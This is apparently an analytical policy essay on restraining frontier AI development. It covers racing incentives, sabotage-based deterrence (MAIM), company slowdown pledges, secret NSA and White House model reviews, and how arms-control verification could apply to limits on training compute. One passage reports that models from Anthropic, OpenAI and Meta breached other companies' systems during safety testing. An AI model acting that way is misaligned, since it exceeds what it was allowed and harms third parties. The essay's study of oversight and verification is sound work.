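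Framing affects the result by changing *w*. If officials in both states think of a lead in AI as extra exports, *w* might be 5. Racing alone would then bring −5, which is worse than −2, so the pause holds. If they later come to see a rival's lead as a threat to national survival, *w* might rise to 12. Racing alone would then bring 2, and the pause would collapse even though the technology and the risk of accidents had not changed.

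Humanity framing changes the other numbers. If both governments become convinced that racing is twice as dangerous as they had thought, so that each state expects to lose 20 if one races and 40 if both do, the thresholds of 8 and 10 rise to 18 and 20. The pause then holds at a *w* of 12.

Aschenbrenner and Deogin can be read as disagreeing about what determines *w*. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, so *w* is large regardless of what anyone says about it. Deogin thinks *w* depends partly on what officials and experts tell each other. Both could be right to some extent, but since nobody has yet built a superintelligence, governments have to estimate *w* with little evidence, and framing can strongly affect their estimates.

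Among other simplifications, the example assumes that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. If one racer were as dangerous as two, so that each state lost 10 either way, A would race whenever it expected B to race, even if *w* were tiny. A mutual pause would still be stable up to a *w* of 8, but only if each state could trust the other or check its compliance. The game also ignores how far one rival is ahead of the other. Formal models of technology races, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), suggest that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. They also suggest that investment in safety can raise the risk if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner.

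### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restraint from within the security frame. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper holds that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security" but rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. It argues that satellites could easily spot such a project, and that China would not passively accept the risk that the United States would either dominate it or lose control of the system.

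*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium on AI development. It argues that armies want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. It also argues that each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on unless compliance could be verified, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and colleagues propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every state expects this, none tries. A rival would start by spying on the developers, then secretly degrade the model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. It might eventually bomb them or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving a data centre underground would not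 help much, they argue, because construction could take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

In the worked example, MAIM lowers the reward for racing alone. With *w* at 20, a lone racer gets 10 and a state that keeps the pause gets −2, so the threat of sabotage has to cut the racer's expected result by at least 12, either through damage or by making success unlikely. This can work while both governments still think in terms of national survival, as long as each believes that its rival can find a dangerous project and will attack it.

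Hendrycks and colleagues recommend ways to keep a confrontation from growing into a war. States should make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, put large data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from groups that deterrence would not restrain. They should also allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a destabilizing project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

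Deterrence would probably slow AI but not stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a permanent halt implausible and warns that the scheme risks military escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. This is a problem for current US policy, because the June 2026 memorandum has the NSA help willing companies protect their technology. Better protection makes models harder to steal, but it also takes away the quieter responses, such as hacking, that MAIM depends on.

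*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to worry about the security frame. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They want governments to stay near Compton's figure, but they also want them to think about AI in terms of rivalry, which by their own account raises the risk officials will tolerate.

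### Company pledges and the UN talks

AI companies have gone further than governments in calling for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

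Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the agreement to slow down broke antitrust law and would give subscribers less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The subscribers say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to a private agreement between rivals, so a slowdown required by law would not raise the same objection.

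A company can still slow down alone. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a much smaller effect, a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

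Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would delay full automation by about two months.

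Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supports coordination with China on safety but wants to keep the export controls. Within the United States he favours a ban under ordinary law, with a statute that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases through a defined administrative process, to avoid secretive decisions. Lifland, by contrast, argues that making AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so the United States should pause research now to show that it is serious and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

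Governments came closest to a mutual prohibition on a narrower subject, weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

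The talks are an imperfect test of what security framing does, because weapons are a security matter however officials describe them. They do show the difficulty in the worked example, since several of the states with most to gain from the weapons refused binding limits. The convention's members decide by consensus, which strengthened those states' position because a single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The states that want a ban could negotiate a separate treaty, as others did for landmines, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

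## What security treatment does to public knowledge of AI risks

People need to know what AI systems can do in order to argue about a ban or a pause, and much of that knowledge starts as a test result inside a company. Suppose a developer discovers, before releasing a model, that it can find serious, unknown flaws in the software hospitals use for patient records. Under the state transparency laws, the public learns part of this finding and can usually see where the company has left something out. If security agencies handle the finding, outsiders may never learn that anyone ran a test.

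### The finding under state law

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from using a model inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment, its results and whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

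In the hospital example, anyone could read in the company's published summary that it had tested the model for hacking ability, and roughly what it found. Security researchers could try to reproduce the result once they had the model, and the state attorney general could sue over a materially false statement about the risk. But the company has to publish the summary only when it releases the model. If it kept the model for its own use, the state's emergency office would receive a confidential summary of the risk, and the public might hear nothing.

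The developer can also black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows much the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In both states the company decides what national security requires, without needing a federal official's agreement. However, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out these duties for New York. The company in the example would have a good reason to remove the details of the flaws until someone had fixed them.

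The finding would not count as an incident by itself, because California's definition mostly requires actual harm. If thieves stole the model's weights and patients died as a result, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. California officials may pass such a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). From 2027 the public will get an annual report with anonymized totals. A legislator could therefore learn what happened at a particular company, while the public would see only the totals.

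Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the other two states, the public mostly has to trust that a company's summary matches its internal records.

### What the civilian laws leave out

New York and California both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the NSA lawfully used a developer's model to break into a foreign army's network, the developer would not have to assess or describe the danger of that use.

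Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption is fairly narrow, since a model sold to both hospitals and armies is still subject to the Act in its civilian uses. The developer of a very capable general-purpose model has to test it and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, whose officials must protect trade secrets and "public and national security interests" under Article 78. Regulators can therefore learn much more than the public can, even though no intelligence agency is involved.

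### How classification works

American officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Only people who have a security clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need the information for their work may read it.

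These rules cover only information that the government owns, commissions, produces or controls. A company's own test result does not become classified just because it is alarming (nuclear weapons data is an exception, since US law treats it as secret whoever produces it). But if the NSA tests the same model, it can classify the result. Company employees with clearances who see that result cannot share it with uncleared colleagues, even the engineers who would have to fix the model.

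The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorized access can challenge a classification. Outsiders can ask for a review or sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but they first have to know roughly what to ask for, and judges usually defer to the agency. Officials normally set a date for declassification within ten years and can extend it to 25. Even ten years is a long time in AI, because researchers published the neural network design behind today's language models less than ten years ago.

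### The finding under federal review

Under the June order, the company with the hospital finding could ask whether its model is covered, but it might not know in advance how officials would decide. The White House went over its review framework with companies on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists researchers, policymakers and US allies among those who don't know what the framework says.

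Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the company in the example planned to release its model's weights, the review would not cover the model, even though nobody could recall it afterwards.

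If the model qualified, the government would keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it gives the public no information about earlier stages, when a company might already be using the model internally.

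The NSA's test and its threshold are secret, so an outside expert cannot judge whether the hospital software was a fair test or whether the threshold was too high. The company can object in private if officials tell it the result. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, reads the June order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Officials at other agencies can also object, since the leaked framework gives several agencies a part in the review. The hospital probably cannot object, because nobody has to tell it about the finding unless it becomes a "trusted partner" with early access.

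Outsiders do not know how a company or hospital becomes a trusted partner. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. A published rule would let a smaller company show that officials had treated it unfairly.

The framework is not classified, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In some ways, officials face fewer limits when they withhold a document informally than when they classify it. They did not have to describe the damage that publication would cause or set a date for release, and the ban on classifying information to restrain competition does not apply. A journalist could request a copy from an agency under the Freedom of Information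 Act, but the act protects companies' confidential business information and does not cover the president's closest advisers.

### What is known about the hidden reviews

Defense One's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies proposed ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. The measures probably overlap with the framework that companies had reviewed at the White House the day before, but the government has published neither.

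The public did hear about the events that prompted this work. Nolan reports that, in the same week, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Companies were still disclosing serious incidents, while the government did not make its response public.

In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He called this in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models or give the reasons, and he could not establish why officials keep the reviews quiet.

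The June order gives no one the power to reject a model, so if the account is right, the administration must have used other powers or the companies must have agreed. A company that is formally refused a licence can usually demand reasons and go to court, but one that gives way to a private request has less to challenge, and its customers may not know about the request.

Even basic facts can be hard to establish, such as who asked for the pause in cryptography research. The *New York Times* named the NSA, while VandeHei wrote only of the administration. Two days after his article, the NSA disputed reports that it had made such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei and the NSA could both be right if another part of the administration made the request. Without a published request, outsiders can only compare anonymous sources with an agency's denial.

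### The civilian testers stop publishing

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, might have given the public a second source of information about AI risks. In May 2026 it announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Later that month the department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible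 time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models for the government.

Members of both parties objected. In his June letter, Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. He had learned of the change from a newspaper, which suggests that Congress is told little. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked the reports.

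In late July the centre and the British AI Security Institute did publish a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials were evidently still willing to publish some warnings about a foreign competitor's product, so the dangers of publishing them cannot fully explain the restriction.

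By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. Outsiders cannot check whether findings are being altered or muted while they remain unpublished.

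In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request is defensible because a model that can find flaws in American networks is dangerous to share before anyone has repaired them, but it also delays the work of a testing body that publishes some of its results and does not answer to the White House.

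### The case for secrecy and its costs

Some of this information should stay secret for a while. If the company in the example published the hospital flaws on the day it found them, criminals could use them before hospitals installed a fix. A published benchmark would also be less useful, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on those exact tasks.

Security agencies may also learn things that the public would not have learned otherwise. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption crisis. He says companies had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress since the summer, and that those talks led the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. He considers the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". Companies might have said less,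 or nothing, if they had expected every conversation to become public.

These arguments justify keeping particular details secret for limited periods. Security researchers already do this without classification. They tell the maker of a faulty program first, commonly allow about 90 days for a repair, and then publish. The arguments do not justify withholding from the public how many models the government has reviewed, which kinds of danger it tests for, or how a company can appeal.

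A Semafor columnist compares AI testing with safety testing for new drugs and cars, which nobody accepts being done in secret, but suspects that the government has little to hide because its methods are still immature. That may be true, but immature tests benefit most from outside criticism, because an expert who sees a bad test can explain how to improve it. If the NSA wrongly concluded that the hospital model was harmless, the error might go unnoticed until someone attacked a hospital.

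The NSA also has conflicting interests in software flaws, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It has reason to get a flaw in hospital software repaired, but might keep the flaw secret to use against foreign targets. Since at least 2017 the US government has had a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but agencies make most of those decisions in secret. Keeping flaws secret can put the public at risk. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a Windows exploit that, according to Microsoft's president, thieves had stolen from the NSA.

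*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight of advanced AI. Overseers with clearances could check the NSA's results without publishing them, which would help guard against errors and conflicts of interest. Voters would still have to trust the overseers, and a rival government would have little reason to.

### Security secrecy and commercial secrecy

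Security treatment did not cause all of these gaps. Companies would keep their training methods and many of their test results from competitors even if the NSA had never tested a model. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the public would probably have the information if civilian officials had been in charge.

| What the public cannot see | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Training methods and most internal test data | Trade secrecy |
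| Model weights | Trade secrecy and the risk of theft |
| Individual incident reports in California | State confidentiality rules for commercial and security interests |
| The NSA's test, threshold and scores | Classification |
| The federal review framework | A White House decision, without classification |
| The civilian centre's unpublished reports | An instruction from White House officials |
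| The models reportedly rejected or pulled back | Undisclosed government reviews |

Security treatment probably caused most of the last four losses. The best evidence is that in late 2024 the civilian institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including tests of their hacking ability, even though the institute's agreements with the companies did not require it to publish. Two reports are a small sample, and those models were far less dangerous than today's. A civilian agency might therefore publish less now, but it would still find it hard to justify withholding the rules of the review.

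The framework is the least clear case. It covers confidentiality and intellectual property, so companies may have wanted some of it kept private for commercial reasons. But a civilian regulator setting rules for an industry would ordinarily publish a draft and invite comments, and the White House could have published the framework without the sensitive passages. Even if a civilian agency took the reviews back, the public could count on seeing the results only if Congress required publication, as California and New York require of companies.

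## International verification between rivals who keep secrets

*Verification* is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Governments can share with a rival what they keep from their own citizens. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, monitored and inspected each other's nuclear forces while telling the public little of what they learned. Treating AI safety as a national-security matter therefore does not by itself rule out verification, even if officials hide test results from the public.

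### Antarctica and the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Under Article VII, each of these countries can name observers, who may enter any station at any time. There is no quota on inspections, and the host cannot refuse one. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964.

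Such openness cost little, because the stations held scientists who had already been sharing data, and no government had weapons there to hide.

In Geneva the same two powers and Britain were trying to ban nuclear tests everywhere, but they could not agree on underground tests. A buried explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the two were often indistinguishable on the seismometers of the time. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded such visits as spying, and the two sides bargained over how many to allow each year.

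| Date | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none by November |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The final gap in the number of visits looks small, but the negotiators also had not settled how large an area a team could search or who would choose which tremors to investigate. Three thorough visits might have been more useful than seven restricted ones. President John F. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven visits were too few.

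In the summer of 1963 the three governments dropped underground tests from the ban. The treaty they signed on 5 August covers the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. It needed no inspectors because each side could detect explosions there without entering the other's territory, for example with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

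Negotiators in Geneva reached an agreement despite secrecy, but secrecy limited it to what outsiders could check. The technology of the time was also partly responsible, because better seismometers would have left fewer unexplained tremors and so fewer reasons to send inspectors.

### Satellites, then inspectors

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could photograph missile sites, and they used them to verify their first agreements limiting long-range missiles, signed in 1972. The agreements limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of warheads, because satellites could count launchers. Each side photographed the other's territory, compared the count with the limit and raised anything odd in a joint commission. Both promised not to interfere with these "national technical means" or conceal weapons from them. The US government did not publicly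 admit that it had photographic spy satellites until 1978, although they had been its main tool for verifying the agreements since 1972.

Cameras could not see inside a factory or a closed canister. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, added on-site inspections. First the two governments exchanged lists of every missile and its location. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned at short notice to make sure no more had appeared. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

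The hardest case was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which made a permitted long-range missile resembling a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out of its gate. They also measured neutrons from closed canisters at bases with the permitted missile, because its single warhead gave off a different pattern from the banned missile's three. Before destroying a missile, each country could remove the warhead and guidance system, so inspectors confirmed the destruction without seeing the most secret parts.

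The Americans had complained about Soviet secrecy for thirty years, and had originally asked to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. When Soviet negotiators became willing to accept this in 1987, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would gain the same right to enter American defence plants, and they withdrew the demand to protect their own secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took inspection into private industry. (The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all.) A member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and the host must then provide *managed access*:

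1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
2. The team secures the edge of the site and watches what leaves while the two sides negotiate over access.
3. The host may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present.
4. Inspectors enter no later than 108 hours after reaching the country.
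5. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not breaking the rules.

Managed access is a way to inspect a site that holds legitimate secrets, but it has little track record. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first quarter-century, no government demanded a challenge inspection, and a 1998 US law lets the president refuse one on national-security grounds. Inspections of declared plants, by contrast, became routine.

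### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A warhead is harder to verify because the measurements that would prove it genuine would also reveal its design. Physicists address this with an *information barrier*, a device that takes the secret measurement and displays only a yes or a no.

The two sides first agree on what counts as a warhead, for instance an object containing more than a certain mass of plutonium of a certain purity. The host puts the object in a closed container beside a radiation detector. Shielded electronics compare the reading with the agreed thresholds, turn on a green or red light, and erase the data. American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) says the project made good progress.

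Both sides have to trust the box, but the host fears it will leak the reading, and the inspector fears the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host keeps the used box.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston went further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), proposing a method in which the detector never records the secret. The inspector needs one warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose that warhead would let 300 neutrons from a beam through at one point. The host secretly loads the detector there with 700 counts, so a matching warhead brings the total to 1,000, the same as at every other point. The inspector sees a uniform image and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through there brings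 the total to 1,150, so the inspector can see that it doesn't match.

The host could try to cheat by loading 550 counts for the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares one detector for the real warhead and one for the object under test, and the inspector randomly decides which detector to use for each. A cheating host then has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in one round and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going undetected in ten.

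### Applying the methods to AI

Unlike a missile silo, which has one use, the chips in a data centre can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes a more basic difficulty. Ideally a treaty would ban dangerous AI development directly, but people do not understand the dangers well enough to write such a rule. It therefore proposes checking something more measurable, whether anyone is using chips for a large training run. This would involve setting aside computers too weak for such a run, such as home PCs, and verifying what the rest are doing.

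The first task is to count the AI chips. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026, gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and required Russia to announce when certain new missiles left the Votkinsk factory. AI chips could have a similar register. Manufacturers would report serial numbers and buyers, owners would report where they installed the chips, and inspectors would check a random sample. Counting is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips, but smuggling, poor records of earlier sales and China's growing domestic production make the count less certain.

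Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually exchange updates constantly, while a chatbot can serve customers from many small groups of chips. Devices on the network cables could help tell the two apart by measuring the volume and timing of traffic without reading its contents. This method is less reliable than it once was, because some newer methods train across slow connections, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, spends much of its computing on generating answers, which looks like serving customers.

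Inspectors can check the records of a training run that a developer has declared. Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights and gives the inspectors a *hash* of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights but cannot be used to reconstruct them. Later, the inspectors choose a stretch of training at random. The developer reruns it from the saved weights on a machine in its own building, and the machine reports only whether the result matches the next fingerprint. Small rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison, and the machine raises the same trust problem as the warhead box.

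| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Location and approximate size | Usable now |
| Chip register and visits | Missing or moved chips | A country's total computing power | Feasible now, with gaps in old records |
| Sensors on cables and power lines | Large runs on declared chips | The kind of work and its timing | Needs development and hostile testing |
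| Rerunning training records | False claims about a declared run | A match or mismatch, if the machine is secure | Tried on small models only |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden uses of those chips | Depends on the design | Years from wide use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects that staff know about | Possibly a great deal | Usable now, but staff need protection |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines methods like these into six layers, so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. On-site inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology by walking through a building, comparing serial numbers and following cables, although the more they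 see, the more the host will want managed access.

A monitoring device on a rival's network could be used to steal model weights or sabotage a training run, and a register of data centres would help a rival choose bombing targets. States accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of their missiles. They would accept it more readily for data centres if inspectors could use equipment that the host had built and both sides had taken apart to inspect.

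### A limit on training, from declaration to challenge

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting rule. The other figures here are invented but realistic. State A declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It plans to use 20,000 of them for a 60-day training run and the rest to serve customers. The run would take

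20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 seconds × 60 days ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations,

less than half the limit.

B's inspectors visit and ask to see 60 chips chosen at random from the register. If A had removed one chip in twenty, the chance that all 60 would be present would be 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors would probably notice. They install sensors on the cables and leave.

A then secretly adds 40,000 of the customer chips to the training run from its first day. The 60,000 chips perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations a day and would pass the limit after 48 days. After a week the sensors detect more than 20,000 chips exchanging data in the pattern of training, but do not show what the chips are training. A says its engineers are testing a new network. B demands a challenge inspection on day eight.

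On the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors would be inside by about day thirteen, when A had used roughly a quarter of the permitted operations. A could hide the model's name and purpose but would have to show how all 60,000 chips had been used. The inspectors rerun parts of the declared training and find that the records cover the work of 20,000 chips. For the other 40,000, A has to produce matching records of another permitted job or admit the larger run. A could also refuse, which would alarm B but prove nothing, so the agreement would have to state in advance what happens if a country refuses.

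The sensors would not cover an undeclared data centre. One with 100,000 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide from satellites. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach the limit. But if better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after two years the same site could produce an equally capable model in under five months. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more data centres and companies under inspection.

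The example works because its limit is a public number. A treaty limiting "covered frontier models", as the June 2026 order defines them, would depend on a classified American test. China could not know what it had agreed to, so the NSA would have to either reveal the test or help create another.

### The end of New START

The US–Russian nuclear treaty shows what verification between hostile governments could achieve and how they lost it. According to the European Leadership Network, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, nearly all classified. Both governments considered the arrangements highly successful.

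Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States was ready to resume them in 2022, Russia refused. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States retaliated in kind. None of this happened because the inspection methods had failed or because Russia had a new secret it could not risk exposing.

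American intelligence could still learn a good deal about Russia's arsenal. The State Department continued to find no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty limits, but reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Analysts can count silos and bombers from satellite images, but warheads inside a missile are much harder to count without visits, so inspectors were most useful for finding small violations.

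New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification, and the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on the two countries interfering with each other's satellites and other national means of verification.

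Because foreign inspectors are now politically implausible, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement in which states would expose their weapons to satellites at agreed times and resume exchanging data. Governments could also use satellites to look for large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are running.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limits, but Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may signal some flexibility, though China had refused to join disarmament talks as recently as February.

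### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI more than they did in 2025, but mainly about warning each other of accidents. In May 2026 they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the plan as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

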